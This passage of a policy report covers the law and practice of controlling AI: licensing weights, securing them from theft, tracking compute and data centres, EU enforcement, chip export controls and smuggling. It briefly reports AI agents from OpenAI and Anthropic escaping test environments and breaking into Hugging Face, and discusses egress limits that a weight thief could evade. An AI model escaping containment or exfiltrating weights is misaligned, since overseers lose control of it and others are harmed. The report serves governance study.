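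An American version of the Chinese licence would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech from the government. In the encryption cases of the 1990s, judges accepted that source code is speech. Challengers would argue that weights are speech too, because researchers study them and publish altered ones to show what they have found, much as programmers read code to learn from it. A rule that makes people ask permission before publishing is a prior restraint, which American courts distrust more than punishment afterwards because an official can suppress a publication by not answering.

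A Harvard Law Review essay traces export law's exemption for widely disseminated software to this concern. Congress has also barred presidents from using one set of emergency powers against "informational materials", a category that, according to the essay, arguably includes Fable 5 and its answers. Legion Legaltech made that argument in its lawsuit.

The opposing argument is that weights are a working part of a machine. In the DeCSS case, the appeals court agreed that a computer program can be speech, but upheld the order against Corley because it targeted what the program did to a locked disc, not any idea the code expressed. The court therefore applied a more lenient test, under which the government needed a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and could not restrict much more speech than that interest required. Weights look even more like machinery than DeCSS does, because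 people could read DeCSS, and some turned it into verse, but nobody can read 405 billion numbers, and no person chose them in order to convey a thought.

How strictly a court reviewed a licensing rule would depend largely on the danger officials cited. A licence for models that can break into computers unaided would regulate a tool. If officials were instead worried that a model explains how to grow a virus, they would be objecting to information, and courts scrutinise restrictions on content much more strictly. The government can still win such cases. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court accepted that expert advice to designated terrorist organisations was speech but upheld a ban on giving it.

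Procedure would also matter. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly and to go before a judge themselves if they wanted to ban a film. A licensing law with published thresholds, a short deadline and prompt court review would have a reasonable chance of surviving a legal challenge, and a far better chance than a private letter that officials used to stop a publication without giving a standard or a deadline.

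### Guarding the file

These licences don't bind thieves, so a government can control a hosted model only as long as the developer can keep the file to itself. The most detailed guide to preventing theft is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues. They identified 38 ways of getting at weights, including bribing or threatening staff, breaking in over the network and tampering with equipment before delivery. They also defined five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker that a developer at that level could probably stop.

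| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicate or disloyal employee | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading intelligence agency, ordinary operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Leading intelligence agency, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

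A careful technology company can reach the second level with well-known methods. To reach the third, it has to gather all copies of the weights on a few closely watched systems, give very few people access to them and look out for disloyal staff. The fourth adds measures such as special hardware that keeps the weights encrypted while the model runs. Nevo and colleagues did not think a developer could reach the fifth level soon or without a government's help. Working at that level would also make ordinary work much slower.

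One of the more useful defences comes from the difference in size between a model and its answers. A token of English text takes up about 4 bytes. If 10,000 people are each receiving 30 tokens a second, the answers add up to

10,000 × 30 × 4 bytes = 1.2 megabytes per second

which fits through a 10-megabit connection. A thief trying to take a file as big as K3's through the same connection would need about two weeks, even with no other traffic in the way, instead of 21 minutes on a 10-gigabit line. A limit on outgoing data thus gives security staff days to notice a theft while customers notice nothing. It does not help if the thief walks out with a disk, and a patient thief could round the weights to fewer bits first to make the file smaller.

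In May 2025 Anthropic reported that it had introduced such limits, among more than 100 security measures. It designed them mainly to stop criminals and ordinary insiders, and explicitly excluded the most sophisticated insiders from its target standard.

Most of the leaks that have become public did not require anyone to defeat strong defences. Meta gave LLaMA to researchers, and someone passed it on. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online after a customer's employee leaked it. In October 2022 intruders got into the code repositories of NovelAI, a small American company, and took its image-generating model. In early 2023 a hacker read OpenAI's internal discussion forum but did not reach the systems on which the company builds its models, the New York Times reported more than a year later.

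Insiders may be the harder problem. Starting in 2022, Google engineer Linwei Ding spent about a year copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and data-centre software. He pasted the contents into a notes program on his work laptop, saved them as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Google discovered this only months after he stopped, and a jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026. The documents were far smaller than a set of weights, and so easier to get past a limit on outgoing data. But the case shows that a trusted employee can go unnoticed for a long time, even at a company with excellent security.

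The July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents is also a warning that a developer might not notice its model's weights being sent out in small pieces. OpenAI overlooked tens of thousands of messages between its own agents. It has not reported that any weights left its control, and machines used for tests do not have to hold them.

No leading developer has publicly reported the theft of a current frontier model's weights. This is weak evidence that no theft has happened, because a spy agency would keep its copy secret and the developer might never find out. A stolen model would have far fewer holders than a published one, and a spy agency would have good reason not to share it. A criminal gang, however, might sell it or post it online, and then it could not be recalled, just as K3 cannot be.

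The law can punish thieves like Ding afterwards, and it has begun to require precautions. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to protect the models and the buildings and machines that house them. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act includes planning for attacks by insiders and by outsiders without state backing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights and to follow what they publish. Neither law requires a developer to withstand a determined operation by a major intelligence agency.

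## How concentrated and how visible is the computing behind frontier models?

A government that cannot track copies of AI models can try to track the computers behind them. Sastry and colleagues argued for this approach in February 2024. Five of the 19 authors worked at OpenAI, and most of the others worked at universities and research institutes. They argue that compute has four properties that make it easier to regulate than data, algorithms or finished models.

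### The four properties

Detectability means that outsiders can notice large amounts of compute. A training algorithm is harder to detect because it fits on a memory stick, whereas the building that houses a leading developer's chips can cover several football fields and needs permits and a power supply before it opens.

Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can stop other people from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. They are also what economists call rival goods, because a chip busy with one person's calculation cannot do another's at the same time, whereas any number of people can use a published dataset or research paper at once. A company that finds a hacker using its chips can regain full use of them by cutting off the hacker's access, but doing so does not remove any files the hacker has already copied.

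Compute can be quantified, unlike the skill of a research team, so officials can write numerical rules about it and check whether they are followed. They can count chips, and manufacturers publish how fast their chips calculate and how much memory they have.

A few companies dominate the main steps in making AI chips, and newcomers need years to catch up, so a government order to one of these companies affects a large part of the world's supply.

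Sastry and colleagues graded each input to training, along with the model that comes out, on all four properties:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

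The paper's grades are judgements, and the "medium" for a trained model's excludability averages two very different cases, hosted models and open-weight ones. The grade for compute's supply chain is the most likely to go out of date, since it depends on which companies lead the industry.

### From the printing machine to the data centre

Chip making begins with lithography, in which a machine uses light to print circuit patterns on a disc of silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. Developing them took decades and billions of dollars. A chipmaker without EUV can print nearly as finely by exposing each layer several times with older equipment, but this is slower, costs more and ruins more chips.

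Most of the EUV machines that matter for AI are in the factories of TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Sastry and colleagues cite 2020 figures in which TSMC had about 90 percent of contract manufacturing for the most advanced chips and Samsung had the rest. TrendForce, a market research firm, put TSMC's share of all contract chip making, including older chips, at about 70 percent in mid-2025. TSMC has begun to make some of Nvidia's chips in Arizona, where it also runs the factories.

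An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Nearly all of it comes from three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. SK Hynix had about 62 percent of the market in the second quarter of 2025, according to Counterpoint Research.

Nvidia designs most AI chips, though its lead depends on what one counts. Sastry and colleagues gave it more than 90 percent of the market for data-centre GPUs. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of shipments in the last quarter of 2025, includes other kinds of AI chip and weights them all by computing power. Nvidia has 65.5 percent by this measure, followed by Google with about 22, AMD and Amazon with 5 each, and Huawei with 3. Leaving out Google's and Amazon's custom chips and comparing only Nvidia with AMD, its main American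 rival in GPUs, gives

2.96 million ÷ (2.96 million + 0.23 million) ≈ 93 percent

in H100-equivalents. So Nvidia has lost ground mainly to large customers that design their own chips, and hardly at all to the other big seller of GPUs. This makes less difference to regulators than it does to Nvidia's shareholders, because TSMC manufactures for Google, Amazon and AMD too.

Ownership of the chips, the last step, is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, equivalent to some 5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies combined had just over 5 percent, and their share has been falling. That figure excludes smuggled chips and any that Chinese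 companies rent abroad.

Companies often use AI chips that they don't own. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent nearly all of theirs from cloud providers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably used less than half. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Google and Meta also use AI chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. A regulator looking for frontier training would therefore have to distinguish it from a much larger amount of ordinary business computing.

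### How far China has got on its own

The companies at the steps of this supply chain with the fewest suppliers are all in the United States or in countries that cooperate closely with it, which gives China a strong reason to build its own supply chain. In 2025, after official sales of Nvidia's chips in China had paused, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of AI compute there, at least by rated speed.

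Huawei is still far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI expects it to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Each Huawei chip is also much slower, so Huawei's output would have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips, less than 4 percent of the 23 million for Nvidia's. Even at the end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range most favorable to Huawei, the figure is only 6 percent.

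Memory is the main bottleneck. Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips will use Chinese-made HBM. Half of the 1.5 million will use a slower type of memory, and most of the rest will use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers brought in. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer Huawei relies on, has no EUV machines and fits about half as many transistors in a given area as TSMC. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese lithography machines to close this gap before 2030.

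China is also catching up fastest in memory. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Even if a Chinese supply chain made slower chips in smaller numbers, American officials could not interrupt it.

DeepSeek wants to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to people familiar with the matter cited by TechNode (2026). Each chip has about half the rated speed of an H100, so together they would equal about 80,000 H100s. They would also take up half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, which helps explain why DeepSeek's schedule depends on Huawei's production.

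### How big a training run looks from outside

How much of this hardware does one training run need? Take a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the amount at which China's draft export controls would apply. An H100's peak speed is about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision Meta used for Llama, and developers get roughly 40 percent of that in practice. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the developer needs

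10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 million) ≈ 29,000 chips

A standard Nvidia server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 per chip, which puts the servers at 37 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds 14 percent for other computer equipment, bringing the total to 42 megawatts, and then 20 to 40 percent for cooling and other building needs, bringing it to about 50 to 59. A rougher rule, that a site draws twice the rated power of its chips, gives about 41 megawatts, so 40 to 60 is a fair range for the whole site.

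Smaller runs scale down in proportion:

| Training compute | H100s needed for 100 days | Power for the computers | Power for the whole site at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 42 MW | 51 to 59 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 4.2 MW | 5 to 6 MW |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.4 MW | 0.5 to 0.6 MW |

The largest of these runs needs a large industrial building with its own substation. A 10²⁵ FLOP run needs only an ordinary commercial data centre, or a few halls in a bigger one, and the site would not stand out from above. The 10²⁴ run fits into 37 servers and uses about as much electricity as 400 or 500 American homes. Sites therefore stop standing out somewhere between the largest run and the 10²⁵ run. Epoch AI warns that it may miss sites below 100 megawatts, so even the site for the largest run could go undetected.

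The power a training run needs also depends on the chips. Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI ranks as the world's largest AI data centre, has the computing power of 1.475 million H100s and uses 1,246 megawatts to run its computers. The 10²⁶ run would need only 25 megawatts for its computers at that efficiency. It would need about 61 megawatts at the efficiency of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses older Chinese chips. Selling China better chips would therefore also make Chinese training runs harder to see, because they would use less power.

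A developer could spread the calculation over a year and need only 7,900 H100s and less than 12 megawatts. Competitors would release newer models in the meantime, but that might not matter to someone who wanted one dangerous model and had no interest in leading the market.

The opposite way to hide a run is to use a site so large that the run needs only a small share of its chips. On paper, Colossus 2 could do the whole calculation in two days, or in a hundred days with 2 percent of its chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. As the largest sites grow, they become easier to find, but a run of any fixed size takes up a smaller share of them.

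In China, Huawei's estimated chip output for 2026 is tiny beside Nvidia's, but it would be enough for 30 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP if the chips ran at their rated speed. Market shares are useful for judging who will lead, but much less useful for judging whether a country can train a model that others consider dangerous.

### Finding data centres from outside

Epoch AI has shown that a small group of researchers can locate data centres without any legal powers. It watches the news, company announcements and social media for hints, then looks for the sites on satellite images. For example, when a New York Times report mentioned Amazon data centres in Mississippi, the researchers searched Madison County for freshly cleared land, found likely buildings and matched them with a known Amazon site in Indiana.

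Rows of cooling units with large fans, a line of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. The cooling equipment also shows roughly how much power the computers use, because nearly all of that electricity turns into heat that the equipment must remove. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building listed almost exactly the same capacity.

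Permits and power records fill some of the gaps. American data centres usually need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application often gives the number and size of the generators and sometimes includes blueprints. Grid operators publish notices of large new customers. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of the power each building could draw, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

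Epoch AI reckons that its estimates of a site's power supply for computing are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure 80 percent of the time. Some initial errors are larger. At a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, the researchers once mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and calculated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for one building. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to read the images, so other groups cannot easily repeat the work.

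The larger problem is incomplete coverage. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, used a dataset compiled mostly from public statements and news reports. The dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputers, though it included about half of those behind the 25 largest training runs. It included about half of Meta's computing power and none of Apple's. Government machines were probably much better represented than company ones, because governments are more open about them. This doesn't help anyone looking for secret company projects.

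Satellite images and permits have improved on this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced the newer database with 13 American sites, and by late 2026 it had grown to 99 sites in several countries. On 3 December Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The interval is so wide partly because the world total is also an estimate. Chip companies do not consistently publish their sales, and most of Epoch AI's sales figures could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Someone on site could easily count the chips, but outsiders do not know where roughly half of them are.

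Data centres in China are harder to study because researchers can find fewer permits. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* traces the history of one site building by building. The researchers concluded that the first building was running in June 2025 because smears of colour on a satellite image showed cooling fans turning. Nine months later, they saw water vapour over its cooling towers but none over a second building, which still had a crane above it, so they judged that the second was not yet fully running. In May, the second building's fans were turning and cars were parked in front. By August 2026, they estimated the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts.

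A government can find large data centres on its own territory much more easily than Epoch AI can, because it can ask the electricity company who its largest customers are and send someone to look. Abroad, it faces much the same limits as Epoch AI, but it also has spies and better satellites. Sastry and colleagues note that a determined state could hide a data centre underground or inside another factory, though at greater cost, and they knew of no AI supercomputer hidden like this.

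### What a visible building does not reveal

Turning fans show that computers are working, but not what they are calculating or for whom. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* says that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, "possibly" owns and uses another site in Inner Mongolia, which has more computing power than Horinger. In America too, the contracts that determine which developer uses which building are often secret.

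DeepSeek reportedly intends to use its 160,000 chips to answer customers' questions and has no current plans to train on them. If it did switch to training, the chips could in theory finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about five weeks, though in practice it would take longer because Huawei's software gets less out of the hardware than Nvidia's does. Satellite images would be very unlikely to reveal the switch. Sastry and colleagues accept that finding a data centre is not enough, and that somebody would have to make its owner monitor and report what customers do.

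A state can regulate frontier training only if it has power over the companies that supply or own the computers. ASML answers to the Dutch government, TSMC mainly to Taiwan's, SK Hynix and Samsung to South Korea's, and Nvidia to the American one. Epoch AI's list of large data centres is heavily American, with 15 in Texas alone, although the researchers also looked hardest in the United States. So only a few states can find and regulate frontier training. Brazil can tell a company what services it may offer Brazilians, but it can't close a factory or refuse an export licence to stop the same company from training a model in Texas.

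Selling a chip also gives the buyer the power to exclude others from using it. The US government can block Nvidia from selling chips to a Chinese company, but after a sale the company decides who uses them, and AI chips last for several years. Governments that try to keep some control over chips after export have to do so through policing.

States that can restrict AI computing may prefer not to, and a chokepoint gives them no control while they allow sales through it. Investment in AI data centres and their equipment amounted to 1.4 percent of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share, and few governments would willingly interrupt spending on that scale. In April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to sell China its H200, a better chip than the one it had previously been allowed to sell there. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues against such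 sales. It calculates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until at least 2028. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so three million of them would equal more than three times Huawei's expected output for 2026. Supporters of the sales reply that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and pay for Nvidia's research.

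Sastry and colleagues also worry that compute governance is "a double-edged sword" that could help authoritarian governments as well as protect the public. Almost everything people do now involves a computer, so a record of who computes what could expose private lives and trade secrets, and would be worth stealing. A mechanism for switching off chips remotely would be useful to a hacker, or to an AI system that had escaped control. Large companies might also persuade regulators to write rules that keep smaller competitors out.

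Compute is easy to govern because a few companies make the chips and a few others own them. A regulator who relies on those companies therefore has little reason to want more of them. The 2024 paper only partly addresses this tension. It describes control over computation as still fairly widely distributed, while acknowledging that a few firms dominate chip making and large data centres. The five biggest chip owners have since increased their share.

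They recommend limiting the rules to industrial amounts of compute, exempting ordinary consumer hardware, and periodically reviewing which machines the rules cover. They would also reserve controls on compute for harms serious enough to justify acting in advance. These limits would exempt a student with a gaming computer and most small companies, but also the 37 servers that can complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run, which is more computation than Meta used to train its 8-billion-parameter Llama.

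## How are chips and data centres policed, and how well does it work?

Any rule about compute depends on someone finding out how much a company has used. Under current laws, the company usually calculates and reports the figure itself.

### Compute thresholds

The European Union, California and the US federal government have all written rules that impose duties on developers whose models exceed a threshold of training compute. None of them banned such models.

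| Rule | Threshold | In force | What developers above it must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP, counting later fine-tuning | Since January 2026 | Report critical safety incidents to the state; the largest developers must also publish safety rules and follow them |
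| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP | October 2023 to January 2025 | Report training plans, security measures and safety tests to the federal government |

In the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, *Article 51* presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can change that threshold, and it can also put a model below it in the same class because of what the model can do. Under *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception.

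The American order also applied to large computing sites, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes as those with a capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second and fast links between the machines. A site needed between 50,000 and 100,000 H100s to qualify, depending on whether one counts 8-bit or 16-bit operations. Meta trained the largest Llama on a cluster of about 24,000, which would have fallen well short. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before many sites of that size existed.

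Ansari finds that neither the EU nor the US has set up an independent technical way to check the figures that developers report. Kimi K3 shows what an official would be up against. With 104 billion parameters active for each token, K3 would pass the European threshold after

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 16 trillion tokens

which is less than half the text that Alibaba used for its much smaller Qwen3-8B. K3 is therefore very likely above the line. But the weights do not record how many tokens went through the network during training. If a developer of a less obvious case reported 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, an official who doubted it would need training logs, bills for chips or a witness.

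*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from a developer, with fines for incorrect or misleading answers. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. In November, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other signatories of an open letter to EU leaders complained that the most demanding duties still rely on developers' own declarations. They wanted the EU to build its own capacity to verify compute use. Uuk (2026) summarised the letter in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

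California's law, SB 53, has the same weakness. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation but has to learn of it first, and the law gives the state no power to inspect data centres. It does protect employees who report serious dangers.

### How the EU reaches foreign developers

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and the EU regulates them through its market. The AI Act covers only models that a company places on the EU market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. A developer in San Francisco can train a model without EU approval, but must comply with the Act once it offers the model in the EU.

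The Commission's powers over these developers began on 2 August 2026. It can demand access to a model for testing, order changes and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that it can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. Those last powers are much less effective against open-weight models such as K3, which people have already downloaded.

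The EU's AI Office used its investigatory powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. In one set of requests, the Office asked developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models in use. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks.

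The Commission faced a harder case with the agents that broke into Hugging Face. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents, and in November it asked for more detail, including how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that formal proceedings against both companies could begin that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

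A legal gap may slow it down. The Act excludes models that a company uses only for research or testing before putting them on the market, and an internal research model had the largest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* argued that the Act applies once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that a model kept in-house is out of scope. Under the official's reading, the Commission could act only after a model had escaped and affected the market. It could not inspect a dangerous model that was still contained in a laboratory, however many FLOP were used to train it.

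Four months is too short to judge the regime by its fines. The Commission has shown that it will punish large American companies under other laws. In July it fined Google €890 million for breaking its competition rules for digital platforms. Staffing may limit enforcement more than willingness does. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety before the new powers began, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Commission is building its own secure environments for testing models, which should make it less dependent on developers for information about a model's abilities, though not about its training.

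### Export controls on chips

American export controls act earlier, on the companies that sell chips. They have restricted sales of the strongest AI chips to China since October 2022. The rules grade a chip by "total processing performance", which is its rated speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For the H100 at 8 bits this is

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

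Since late 2023, chips that score 4,800 or more have needed a US licence for export to China, as have some slower chips that are fast for their size. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores about 2,400, for Chinese customers. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 as well, and in July it agreed to grant such licences.

In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences case by case for chips scoring below 21,000, provided their memory is not too fast. The H200, which has the same score as the H100, qualifies, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips score too high. The exporter has to certify that American customers will not face shortages, a laboratory in the United States has to test the chips, and shipments to China may not exceed half the volume sold in the United States.

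The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the export controls on chips. In 2025 it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a Center for a New American Security report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist.

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so it is worth seeing how far the known deals go. In August 2024 The Information described eight smuggling networks, each of which claimed to have completed deals worth more than $100 million. The same month, a trader told the New York Times about a $103 million shipment of servers with more than 2,000 of Nvidia's best chips, or about $50,000 a chip. Eight deals of $100 million at that price come to

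$800 million ÷ $50,000 = 16,000 chips

if the smugglers were telling the truth. Anything above this depends on a guess about the deals that no journalist heard of. Grunewald and Fist put the total for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. The low estimate would not supply one 100-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, while the median would supply almost five, if all the chips were as good as H100s and ended up in the same place. So the range runs from a nuisance to a serious failure of policy.

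Prosecutors have found some large schemes. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Others in the scheme allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. Singapore charged three men with fraud in early 2025 over servers worth about $390 million that the men had sent to Malaysia.

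The largest case came in March 2026, when federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders. They allegedly arranged the sale of about $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company in Southeast Asia, which had many of them repacked and sent on to China. According to the indictment, the group filled a warehouse with dummy servers to satisfy inspectors. At $50,000 a chip, $2.5 billion would buy 50,000 chips. If even half of those reached China through one customer, the smaller estimates of smuggling look too low.

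Fraud also succeeds further up the supply chain. TSMC made more than two million pieces of silicon for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, and they ended up in Huawei's AI chips. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and reported the matter in October 2024, but Huawei kept the silicon. No smuggling case so far has involved as many chips as Sophgo's orders.

Once chips are in China, it is difficult to prove where they came from. Moonshot's staff said in an online question session in November 2025 that they trained on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. Nvidia could sell H800s to Chinese companies until October 2023, so whether a particular H800 is there legally depends on when it arrived, which can't be determined from a model's weights. In February 2026 an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained a model on Blackwell chips, which no one may ship to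 China. The official would not say how the government knew.

A Chinese company can also use chips abroad instead of importing them. The Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025 with suitcases of hard drives holding 80 terabytes of training data. Their employer had rented about 300 Nvidia servers there. At eight chips per server, that is about 2,400 chips, nearly enough for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. The engineers planned to bring the finished model home the same way. This was legal because no chips had entered China. The Commerce Department's rule of November 2026 restricts remote use of American AI chips abroad, but it is too recent to have an enforcement record.

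The controls have failed to prevent Chinese companies from training strong models, some of them on chips the companies were never supposed to have. They have done better at making it harder. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. The controls probably also help explain China's small share of the world's AI compute, though some of that gap would exist anyway because American companies spend more.

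### Customer checks by cloud companies

OpenAI and Anthropic, like the engineers in Malaysia, mostly rent their chips, and the companies that rent them out could tell a government a good deal. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies renting out large amounts of compute should secure the models they store, record how much each customer uses, verify customers' identities and claims, and cut off those who break the law. Banks and airlines already check identities and keep records for governments.

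A cloud company's billing records are enough to pick out the few customers who matter. Even if an H100 ran at its full rated speed, which never happens, it would need

10²⁵ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 3,600) ≈ 2.8 million hours

to reach the European threshold at 16-bit precision. At the $2 an hour that Hyperstack charged for each H100 in its K3 test, that costs about $5.6 million. Training in 8-bit numbers could halve the figure. A provider can therefore ignore every customer who spends less than a couple of million dollars, without looking at what any of them is doing. For the few who spend more, it can compare power use and network traffic with the patterns typical of training.

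A provider cannot see from outside what data a customer trained on or whether it ran a required safety test. Heim and colleagues accept that checking either would require access to the customer's code and data. They also recognise that Google and Meta own their data centres and would be reporting on themselves, and that Microsoft and Amazon have large investments in the developers they serve. A customer can also divide its work among several providers, none of which sees the total.

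American law has come close to requiring such checks. Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify foreign customers and report when one of them trained a very capable model. Commerce proposed detailed rules in January 2024 but had not completed them when the order was revoked a year later. In California, SB 1047 would have made operators of large clusters check any customer, domestic or foreign, who bought enough compute to train a frontier model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and its successor, SB 53, does not require these checks. The EU's AI Act puts its compute-based duties on developers and has no comparable requirement for the companies that rent them chips.

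The existing duties come from export law. Under the January 2026 rule, a Chinese buyer of H200s must have procedures for checking who uses them remotely. The November rule gives providers abroad a reason to identify their customers, since they cannot obey a limit on remote users without knowing who those users are. These duties are meant to keep chips from China. A domestic American developer could still rent enough chips for a 10²⁶ FLOP run, and no law would require the provider to tell the government.

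### Registries and location checks

Export controls end at the sale, and the smuggling cases show that governments know little about where chips go afterwards. A registry would give every advanced chip an identity number and record each owner from the factory to the scrapyard. Fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips of the relevant kind in 2023, according to research that Ansari cites, so the first entry for each chip would be easy to collect. He expects a working registry to need engineering but no new science. Later entries would be harder to keep accurate, because a seller who is willing to build dummy servers would also file false records, and chips are hard to detect at a border. Guards can detect uranium by its radiation, but a chip emits nothing that distinguishes it from other electronics.

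The chip itself could report where it is. Suppose an exporter declares that a chip is in Singapore. A trusted computer in that city, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its manufacturer built in, and returns it. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way. Nothing travels faster than light, so the chip must be within

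300,000 km per second × 0.005 seconds = 1,500 km

of the landmark. Light in a glass fibre covers only about 200,000 kilometres per second, which cuts the distance to about 1,000 kilometres. The southern coast of Hainan, where China's nearest large cities are, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. The chip is not in a Chinese data centre.

This method is hard to cheat because a smuggler can only add delay, which makes a chip seem further from the landmark than it is. But it only shows that the chip is somewhere within a circle around the landmark. A landmark in Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border, so an answer in 10 milliseconds would leave much of southern China inside the circle. To exclude China, the answer would have to arrive in about 1 millisecond, and the chip may need longer than that just to sign the number.

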